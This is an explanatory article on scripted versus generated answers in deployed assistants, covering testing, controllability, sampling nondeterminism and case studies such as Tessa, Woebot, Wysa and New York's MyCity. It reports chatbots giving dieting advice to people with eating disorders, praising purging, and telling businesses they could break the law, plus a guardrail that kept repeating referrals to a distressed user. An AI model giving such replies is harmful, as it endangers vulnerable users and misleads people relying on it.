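# Reviewed and Generated Answers in Deployed Assistants: Predictability, Testing and Control

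## What are reviewed and generated answers?

An assistant is a program that answers people's questions in ordinary language on behalf of an organisation, such as a hospital or a benefits office. The organisation that deploys the assistant and is responsible for it is its operator, though another company often developed the underlying model. A reviewed answer is one that a person wrote or approved before the assistant could give it. A generated answer is one that a language model composes when the assistant is used, and the user is normally the first person to read it. A scripted assistant can give only reviewed answers, selected by rules or a classifier.

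Scripted assistants came first, and they lasted longest in sensitive fields. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) reported that most chatbots for fields like health counselling were pre-scripted, because the output of a language model is "never fully predictable". The paper was about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and models have improved greatly since. Meanwhile, operators have begun to replace reviewed answers with generated ones, sometimes badly, as with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

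In a hypothetical example, a council runs a housing-benefit assistant with 400 reviewed answers, and claimants ask it 10,000 questions on an average day. The council is considering generated answers because some claimants have circumstances that none of the 400 fits well. The council's intended bounds are the set of replies it would accept for a given question and claimant. The reply "You must report this within one month" may be within the bounds for one claimant and outside them for another.

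### How a scripted assistant finds its answer

*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) describes the usual parts of such an assistant. Developers first list the intents, which are the goals a user may have. For each intent, they supply sample phrases and attach an action, which is either sending a fixed text or performing an operation in another system, such as booking an appointment. When a message arrives, a classifier trained on the sample phrases assigns it to an intent, and the assistant carries out the attached action. If a necessary detail is missing, the assistant asks a stored follow-up question ("On which date?"). If no intent fits, a fallback answer invites the user to rephrase.

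The matching can be simple arithmetic. *KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) presents an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu gathering that draws tens of millions of people. An encoder turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The program compares this vector with those of about 520 sample questions in English, Hindi and Marathi, each labelled with one of 26 intents, and takes the label of the closest. No language model writes anything at this stage. The similarity score also serves as a measure of confidence.

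So claimants can type anything at all into the council's assistant, and 400 things can come back. At two minutes per answer, one official can read the entire stock in 13 hours and 20 minutes. (A template such as "Your appointment is on [date]" stretches the count a little, since the official reads the template and not every possible date.)

That reading checks the texts but not how they are matched to questions. A wrong match sends someone an approved text that does not answer their question, and *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of the classic design. If the council's classifier mismatched 2% of messages, 200 people a day would get the wrong text.

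### How a language model composes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a token that marks the end. If $x$ stands for everything the model received and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

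$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on every token before it, so one token sampled early can change the rest of the answer. Suppose the council's model has produced "You must report this within" and gives "one" a probability of 0.92 and "three" a probability of 0.05. About one in twenty replies that reach this point will then state a deadline starting with "three", and the sentences that follow will probably be consistent with it.

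Operators usually add instructions or documents to a model's input. The system prompt gives the model the operator's standing instructions before the user's message. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Both additions change $x$ in the formula. They make the answers the operator wants more likely, often by a large margin, but they do not restrict the model to a list of permitted answers.

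A guardrail is a check, separate from the model, that can block or replace a question or an answer. A strict guardrail also produces false refusals, where it blocks requests the assistant should have answered. Models produce false refusals too, by declining such requests.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, nine of which explicitly reported using prompts to steer the model. Fewer combined retrieval, filters and rules in layers. When software in one of the layered systems detected a message about self-harm, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent a rule-based reply with crisis lines, so the user received a reviewed answer rather than a generated one. Across the 21 studies, documented failures still included missed suicidal ideation and inaccurate clinical information.

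How many answers could a model give? Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, which is roughly 75 English words. Each position has 50,000 possibilities, which gives

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100}\times 10^{400} \approx 7.9\times 10^{469}$$

different sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no working assistant would produce, so this number overstates the council's problem.

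Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) offer a way to correct for that in *LLM Probability Concentration*. Their branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty as the model's actual choices. On science and mathematics questions, they measured 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 2024, and 1.23 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model from 2025. Values this close to 1 mean that most tokens are nearly determined by the text before them.

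Even so, the choices multiply with each token. Over 100 tokens, a factor of 1.28 gives $1.28^{100} \approx 5\times 10^{10}$, or about fifty billion effective answers to a single question, and a factor of 1.23 gives about a billion. This is a rough extrapolation from exam questions to benefit questions, and many of the answers would differ only in phrasing. But an official reading one answer a minute without stopping would need around 100,000 years to finish the fifty billion. Yang and colleagues also found that the factor jumps when unexpected text enters the context. They tested random tokens and surprising feedback on a plan, but not odd questions from the public. If the effect carries over to those, the possible answers vary most for the questions the operator least expected.

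### Predictability, testability and controllability

Predictability is how well someone who knows the system can predict its answers. This can mean predicting the exact words or only whether they will be acceptable. For generative systems, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends forecasting acceptability, since people use such systems partly for text they could not have anticipated. *PredictaBoard* (2025) formally defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any forecaster with a given budget can reach. The budget matters because scripted replies take much less work to forecast word for word than generated ones. An official with the list of 400 answers can forecast the scripted reply to "how do I appeal?" in seconds. To learn the exact words of a generated reply, the official has to run the model, and each run shows only one of the replies it could give.

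Testability is how far tests before release can establish what the assistant will do in use. Every test needs a test oracle, a way of deciding whether an answer is right, which can be a fixed text, a rule, a person or another model. Scripted assistants can use a simple oracle. Clerissi and Micucci describe Botium, a testing tool that compares each reply with a file of acceptable replies and passes the test if any entry matches. A generated answer will rarely match such a file word for word, so the operator has to rely on rules, people or models, all of which make mistakes. Squoring, a vendor of software tools, reproduces an ISO/IEC definition that bases testability on whether someone can design an objective and feasible test of a requirement. Generated answers mainly make it harder for the test to be objective.

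Scripted assistants are hard to test in full because users can phrase a question in endless ways. Clerissi and Micucci report from preliminary experiments that existing tools mostly test single exchanges and cannot explore longer conversations. The operator can try to learn what the tests miss through a staged release, opening the system to larger and larger groups and deciding at each step whether to continue or stop.

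Controllability is how reliably the operator can make an intended change to the answers without causing other changes. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) requires less than this, only that a system can show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions. An assistant with good logs and an off switch would arguably meet that requirement. The council needs more because, when the rules on lodgers change, it wants to correct what claimants read about lodgers without changing anything else.

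An official can edit one reviewed answer without changing the other 399. Editing the sample phrases is riskier, because a new phrase can become the closest match for messages that used to match a different one. With generated answers, a new line in the system prompt becomes part of $x$ for every question, so any answer may change.

BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of an international standard, has separate entries for predictability and controllability, and in practice an operator can have control without predictability. Suppose the council sets its model always to choose the most probable token, and this works perfectly, so the same question gets the same text every time. A man then asks whether he can claim if his landlord is his aunt, which nobody has asked before. The settings already determine the reply, but no one at the council can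 say what it will be without running the model. Exact repetition lets the operator predict answers only to questions it has already tried.

A chatbot's replies can also vary when they all come from a database that someone can read through. Başar and colleagues mention an HIV-counselling chatbot that uses such a database. Its developers made it skip the top-ranked answer at random so that it would sound less repetitive.

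The council could also control some of what the assistant says without being able to predict the rest. It could use a guardrail to block the whole topic of appeals overnight without knowing what the assistant will answer about lodgers. Conversely, it might know from its logs that the model ends most replies with an offer to estimate the claimant's entitlement, but find that no instruction reliably stops it.

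### Five designs from fixed script to free text

Operators have reasons to want more than a script. Başar and colleagues point out that a finite stock of replies becomes repetitive, and that writing a new stock for each field takes a lot of labour. It is harder to show that the extra flexibility benefits users. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of chatbots for depression and anxiety. Rule-based chatbots had a small benefit for depression (a standardised difference of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.51). Chatbots built on language models had a higher estimate, 0.41, but the interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which is compatible with either considerable harm or a very large benefit.

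The council can choose among five designs, ranging from scripted to unscripted answers. Its choice determines what an official can read before any claimant does.

| Design | What the council can read in advance | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed script | All 400 answers and the rules that lead to them | A rule leads to the wrong answer, or to none |
| 2. Model selects a reviewed answer | All 400 answers | The model picks the answer to a different question |
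| 3. Model rewords a reviewed answer | The 400 originals | The rewording changes the meaning |
| 4. Model writes from approved documents | The documents | The model combines passages wrongly, or adds to them |
| 5. Model writes freely | The system prompt | The answer has no approved source at all |

Designs 1 and 2 are both scripted assistants. Du and colleagues class a chatbot as rule-based if it follows rules, decision trees or fixed options and cannot compose its own content. The KumbhDoot assistant fits design 2 for most of its traffic, because the program finds the closest approved record and ordinary code formats it for display.

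Olisaeloka and colleagues give examples of the other three designs. Ana, a mental-health chatbot, retrieved verified content where it existed and had GPT-3.5 rephrase it (design 3). VCounselor retrieved passages based on a psychiatric diagnostic manual to guide the model's replies (design 4). HopeBot ran a depression questionnaire on GPT-3.5 Turbo with structured prompts and no special training. It is design 5, even though the prompts specified the order of the questions and the scoring.

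The largest change comes between designs 2 and 3, because from design 3 onwards nobody at the council sees the exact wording of an answer before the claimant does. Even when the source text is approved by the council, rewording it can reverse its meaning. For example, "you may lose your benefit unless you report this" and "you may lose your benefit if you report this" differ by a single word. Techniques for restricting what a model can write reduce the difference between the two designs to varying degrees.

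Working systems often mix the designs. A newer version of the Woebot chatbot took its answers from a curated library and used a language model only where the library lacked a suitable answer. Başar and colleagues proposed a system in which one model ranks human-written and newly generated candidates together, so either kind may reach the user. Intent classifiers have a new use in such systems. According to *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026), developers now use them to choose which model or tool should handle a message and when to apply a guardrail or a fallback, and some send only ambiguous messages to an expensive model.

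In a system that mixes reviewed and generated answers, the order of the checks matters as much as the checks themselves. The KumbhDoot design calls a language model only when a request requires combining several pieces of information, when retrieval is not confident enough, or when the answer depends on live data. The model writes from the retrieved records, and a final step deletes any citation that does not match one of them. This step removes invented sources but does not catch sentences that misstate real ones. Sakalkar and colleagues have not yet reported a controlled evaluation. An operator would also want to examine the odd order of steps in their published algorithm, which searches its store of past answers for a similar question before it checks the message for emergency phrases. A report of a lost child that resembled a routine question closely enough would therefore receive the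 approved answer to the routine question.

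## What happened when generated answers replaced reviewed ones?

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

In the spring of 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa instead. Six paid employees and about 200 volunteers had handled calls from nearly 70,000 people in the previous year, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). NEDA attributed the closure to rising call numbers, long waits and legal liability. Former workers called the closure anti-union because the staff had recently decided to unionise.

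Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what came next. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built Tessa with funding from NEDA. The team chose a scripted design for the version they tested because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said that Tessa, by design, "couldn't go off the rails".

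Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022, Cass made what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a systems upgrade, which included an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used a generative model, so Tessa could now give answers that nobody had written.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell told reporters that NEDA called her account a lie in a social media post, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist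 who treats eating disorders, got similar advice when she tried the chatbot. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people. Many diet leaflets contain similar figures. The advice was outside NEDA's intended bounds because of who was asking, so a test oracle that checked only whether it was reasonable for an average adult could have passed it.

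NEDA and Cass disagreed about who had authorised the change. Rauws said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023, and that Cass had dealt with it right away. Thompson said she did not know which event he meant. If Rauws was right, NEDA had seen at least one unacceptable generated answer before Maxwell's, though it may not have known that a model had composed it. Both organisations apologised. The page on *Cass* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists Cass as Tessa's developer and both organisations as deployers.

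Whoever was right about the contract, the system whose tests NEDA had relied on was no longer running. Those tests covered a set of prewritten replies, so they were not evidence about the feature that Cass added later. Press coverage also still described the old system. On 31 May, the day after the withdrawal, Morris reported that Tessa had a limited number of programmed responses, citing its creator.

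NEDA could have detected the change easily, because a single reply that is not on file shows that a scripted assistant has changed. The council from the housing-benefit example could send its assistant fifty test questions every night and compare the replies with its 400 answers. It would notice an upgrade like Cass's as soon as one question triggered a generated reply. The fifty should include some odd questions, since a vendor is most likely to use a generative feature where the script has no answer. Nobody would need to judge whether the new replies are good.

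### When the approved answer is the wrong one

Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, had also complained about Tessa in October 2022. She had received a message urging her to choose healthy snacks like fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said this text was part of the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, somebody had put text into the script that the operator would not have accepted, and human authorship had not prevented the harm. Ostroff thought it made no difference to a person with an eating disorder whether the text was scripted or generated.

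More often, the text itself is acceptable but doesn't fit the user's situation. In 2018 reporters tested two mental health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, for the BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse*. Both apps were rated as available to children. A tester wrote as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that this showed "how much you care about connection and that's really kind of beautiful". When the tester added that they were scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced. Wysa replied to a similar message that the user seemed "to be doing well overall", suggested a psychologist and displayed a cartoon whale with the words "keep swimming". Neither app told the tester to seek emergency help.

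The tester also told Wysa about never feeling thin enough and vomiting on purpose. Wysa asked what the tester was looking forward to that day. The tester answered "throwing up", and Wysa replied that it was nice to learn what made them happy.

That last reply would be good if the user had been looking forward to seeing a sister. Its writer had approved it for a particular point in a conversation, based on an assumption about what people would type there, so someone reading only Wysa's texts would probably have missed the fault.

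Both apps did recognise messages that suggested self-harm, and directed users to helplines and emergency services. Their developers had evidently planned for self-harm but not well enough for abuse. An NHS trust that had recommended Wysa to young people said it had tested the app extensively with staff and young people, but testing had not revealed the gap. Woebot's makers responded by updating the software for the phrases the BBC had used, which would not necessarily help a child who chose different words. They also added a check that users were over 18. Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, agreed that conversational AI could not adequately detect crises among children.

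Approved safety messages can misfire too. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. Most of them had run into guardrails, which can reply to signs of distress with a prewritten warning or a referral to a professional. One woman told her chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and that it had not helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. Another interviewee, aged 18, felt rejected, as if he or she had lost the last chance to talk to anyone. A referral is probably the best single text for everyone in distress, but it did not suit the person who had just tried it. (The interviewees were mostly enthusiasts for generative chatbots, so they may have been quicker than others to resent the interruption.)

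If no text fits, the user gets the fallback answer or another menu. Customers complain about this often enough that New York City proposed a rule against it in October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to offer customers a person to talk to. They would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that do not answer their questions and giving irrelevant or incorrect information. Repeated, unhelpful menus are typical of scripts, while incorrect information can come from either kind of assistant.

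*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) describes Wysa as a formerly rule-based chatbot that now combines generative AI with a deterministic framework. Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, tested Wysa and two other apps for its risk assessment *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). Its researchers posed as teenagers and saw Wysa celebrate purging and rapid weight loss, which is similar to what the BBC saw eight years earlier. A hybrid can fail because a classifier chose the wrong text or a model wrote a bad one, and the user can't tell which.

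### Trials that compare the two kinds

Journalists and advocacy groups choose test messages to expose failures, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often an assistant fails or to determine whether its users are better off. Trials can be used to measure whether users are better off, at least in principle.

The pooled results from Du and colleagues were inconclusive about the effect of generated answers on depression and anxiety. For anxiety, rule-based chatbots had an estimated benefit of 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.37), and chatbots built on language models had an estimated benefit of 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76). Direct comparisons favoured language models by 0.10 for depression (interval −0.57 to 0.75) and by 0.53 for anxiety (−0.26 to 1.31), where negative values favour rules.

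Nine of the 15 studies tested rule-based chatbots and six tested language models, and the language-model estimate for depression rests on only three. Most of the 15 studies were randomised, but none randomly assigned people to one kind of chatbot or the other, so differences in the participants or the length of treatment could explain part of the gap. Siddals and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that did find generative chatbots more effective against psychological distress. Rule-based chatbots were not significantly better for depression than self-help books (0.24, P = .40), which are also reviewed text.

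These studies cannot reveal rare serious harm. They measured symptoms on questionnaires, and Du and colleagues excluded studies of people at risk of suicide, the people most likely to be harmed by a bad reply. More studies of the same type would narrow the intervals but still could not reveal such harm.

The only trial here that randomised people between reviewed and generated answers came from Woebot's maker. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, randomly assigned 160 US adults to a generative version of Woebot (81 people) or a rules-based version with the same features (79 people) for two weeks in late 2023. Participants did not know which version they had. In the generative version, software screened every message before it reached a language model. If the software detected signs of intended harm, it withheld the message from the model and offered the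 user helplines. Further checks screened what the model wrote.

| Measure | Generative version | Rules-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem correctly understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average number of exchanges | 267 | 342 |

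The large difference between the versions was in how often Woebot correctly identified the problem a user described. Two team members measured this by counting how often users confirmed that it had. The rules-based version was wrong nearly a third of the time, but its users were about as satisfied as those with the generative version. Users also could not tell which version they had. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone had to choose one of the two, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

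After the trial, the company's reviewers checked all 2,207 generated replies for safety and found no failures. A reply failed if it gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Four replies passed although the reviewers disliked them. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The results section counts all four as passes, but the limitations section calls the three Spanish replies a "guardrail break". A reply that overlooked a user's distress would also have passed if it did none of the four forbidden things. Much of what Woebot and Wysa sent the BBC in 2018 would arguably have passed too.

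Zero failures in 2,207 replies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each reply fails independently with probability $p$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty satisfies

$$(1-p)^{2207}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.00136$$

or about one reply in 740. An assistant with that failure rate and the council's 10,000 questions a day would produce about 14 failures daily. Replies to the same person are not really independent, so it is more cautious to count people. With 81 people and no failures, the same calculation allows a rate of up to 3.6%, or one person in 28.

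The trial was far too small to detect rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a group of 81 would have less than a 1% chance of including such a user. A trial would need about 30,000 people in the generative group to have a 95% chance of including even one. Campellone and colleagues also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. They state that they did not size the trial to detect differences between the groups. They all worked for Woebot Health.

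The models were old even when the paper appeared, with most features running on text-davinci-003, from 2022. Newer models write better, but they still fail in rare cases. Golden and Aboujaoude report a later benchmark of five general-purpose models on messages from people in crisis. Harmful replies were rare and clustered in certain models and certain types of crisis. The benchmark's creators argued that safety in this field should be judged by a system's worst replies, not its average performance.

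Scripted and generative chatbots have both done well in other trials that compared them with little or no treatment. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, the first randomised trial of the scripted Woebot, found a significant reduction in depression among college students after two weeks, compared with a group that received only information. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues assigned 210 adults to a generative chatbot, Therabot, or to a waiting list. Therabot's users improved significantly more at four and eight weeks. The trial had no scripted arm, so it cannot show whether generation was responsible. It was also too small to reliably detect rare harm. Even if all 210 adults had used Therabot, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would have had about a 2% chance of appearing.

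### MyCity, the business chatbot

Most operators use assistants for more ordinary work than therapy. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules, promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and roughly fits design 4 in the list of five, where a model writes from approved documents.

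The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (29 March 2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate by source of income. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Later coverage added that the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The first half of the chatbot's answer about tips was correct. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes it citing the city's information that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer. The chatbot then said that the employer could "therefore" take a portion. An employer who checked the citation would have found a real, accurately described rule that did not support this conclusion.

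The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" and promised to fix them (Brooklyn Eagle, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). His chief adviser compared the chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. The city's technology office told Engadget that thousands of people had already received timely, accurate answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). That may be true, but the reporters picked their questions and the city did not say how many answers had been inaccurate, so neither account gives an error rate.

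Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, thought the city should not be discovering its chatbot's errors in public. She called its approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. A city commissioner had made a similar point at a panel that March. He mentioned Air Canada's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said that a government could not risk losing trust that way even once.

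The city edited the chatbot's web page to describe the chatbot as a beta product and tell visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), when reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could. The edit to the page had no effect on what the model wrote. The reporters also asked twice, in identical words, whether tenants could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs. The answers differed drastically from the flat "no" that a tenant lawyer had received, and the reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot at the time.

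Over the next two years the city improved some of the answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Narrowing the range may well have prevented errors, but it also reduced the broad coverage that would lead an operator to choose generated answers. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said ending it would save around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken down the chatbot, which had been open to the public for more than two years, and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

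Generation was only part of the problem. The chatbot belonged to a larger overhaul of digital services, also called MyCity, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that this project was "poorly managed." A better-run project might have tested the question about tips before launch, since it is an obvious question for an employer.

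### Why some operators keep scripts and others give them up

People who defend scripts mostly argue from the worst case. When the BBC published its tests, Wysa's maker, Touchkin, replied that no software, and perhaps no human, would ever detect every report of abuse. It said it could ensure that Wysa "does not increase the risk of self-harm even when it misclassifies user responses". This is a good argument because the number of scripted answers is finite. An official can consider the worst message that each of 400 answers might follow, and rewrite the answer if the combination is dangerous. Touchkin had evidently not finished checking its answers this way in 2018. Generated answers can't be checked this way because there is no list to work through.

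Woebot Health made a different argument when it previewed the results of its trial. In cognitive behavioural therapy the user does most of the work, by examining and rewriting their own thoughts, so "success does not depend on perfect understanding". Woebot also told users what it had understood and asked whether that was right, so they could correct it. The company thought clinicians had already refined these techniques over decades and a cleverer chatbot would add little to them. The trial fits this view, since people were satisfied with a version that misunderstood them almost a third of the time. In March 2024 the company noted that its writers still composed all the text users saw.

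The argument does not apply well to the council. A patient, well-structured conversation will not help a claimant who asks about lodgers unless it gives them the rule about lodgers.

Joe Braidwood co-founded Yara AI, a generative therapy app, and shut it down in 2025. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes him as writing that when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous".

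Woebot closed on 30 June of the same year, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Golden and Aboujaoude attribute the closure to a broad preference for generative systems and to regulatory uncertainty. Darcy attributed it to the cost and difficulty of meeting the demands of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, according to Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025). She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it. Neither explanation is evidence that Woebot's scripts had become less safe or less helpful.

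Supporters of generation point first to the people who get no help. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". He estimates that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. This shortage is an argument for automation in general, since a script can also serve each additional patient at no greater cost.

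The argument for generated answers in particular has to rest on replies that scripts cannot provide. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that rule-based systems often could not handle long exchanges or emotionally complicated messages, which frustrated users, while language models can respond to what a person wrote. Siddals and colleagues heard much the same from the users they interviewed. A British man who had tried both kinds called the scripted apps "frustratingly dumb". Several interviewees used generative chatbots in ways that no scriptwriter would have planned for. One woman, who had broken off contact with her family, asked ChatGPT to play her father so that she could hear him forgive her. An American woman who had suffered several losses in a row said that without her chatbot she "would not have survived this way".

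Nineteen interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, or how many people had bad ones and stopped using the chatbots. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, said its results also showed how much critical work remained before generative AI was ready to treat people.

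## Why can the same question get different answers?

A scripted assistant normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same message, but an assistant that generates its answers may not. When New York City's chatbot gave varying answers about rent, The Markup's reporters suspected that the city was changing it. They may have been right, but generated answers can also differ when nobody has changed anything.

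### Random sampling and temperature

The most familiar cause is the random draw that picks each token. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that some systems let the operator choose. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely tokens, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together. In the council's example, the model gave "one" (month) a probability of 0.92 and "three" a probability of 0.05, or odds of about 18 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 339 to 1, and at 2 they fall to about 4 to 1. At 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

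The council might therefore set the temperature to 0, but several current models do not allow it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. Anthropic recommends steering the model with prompts instead. OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion* that support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quoted an error message from a model that accepted only the default temperature of 1.

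Operators have lost less than they might think, because Anthropic says that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models either.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the same scores always produce the same token, but the scores can change slightly because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a computer that keeps only three digits and therefore gets 1,250 when it adds 1,230 and 23.4. Each addition can lose digits in this way, so the total depends on the order of the additions.

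The order depends on how busy the server is:

1. The server handles the requests of many users together, in a batch, because its chips work more efficiently that way.
2. The size of the batch determines how the software divides the additions among the chip's cores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give an example with two cores. If there is only one request, each core adds up half of its numbers and the software then combines the two halves. If there are four requests, each core takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers from first to last.
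3. The two orders round differently, so the same token gets a slightly different score.
4. If the two best tokens were nearly tied, they can swap places.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the answer can change too.

Suppose the council's computer keeps three digits, and the score for "one" is the sum of 1,000 and seven 4s. The exact total is 1,028. The score for "three" is 1,010 in any order. On a busy server, a single core adds the numbers for "one" from first to last. Each time it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, so "three" wins. On a quiet server, one core gets 1,000 for the first half and the other adds four 4s to get 16. The sum of 1,016 rounds to 1,020, so "one" wins. The claimant's deadline has changed because fewer other people were using the server. (Real systems usually keep more digits in their running totals, so only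 much closer ties can flip.)

The answer to a question can depend on the other requests the server receives, which the user cannot see or control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would send the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from a graphics chip's cores finishing in an unpredictable order. It multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time.

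To measure the effect, the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across many prompts. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and then again at six requests per second. Typically the first few hundred tokens were the same in both runs, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs of answers diverged almost at once. Their meanings may not have diverged, since one extra word shifts the position of every token after it.

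### What it costs to make the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the programs that do the additions so that they use the same order for every batch size. With the new programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, but the company had put little effort into optimising the programs.

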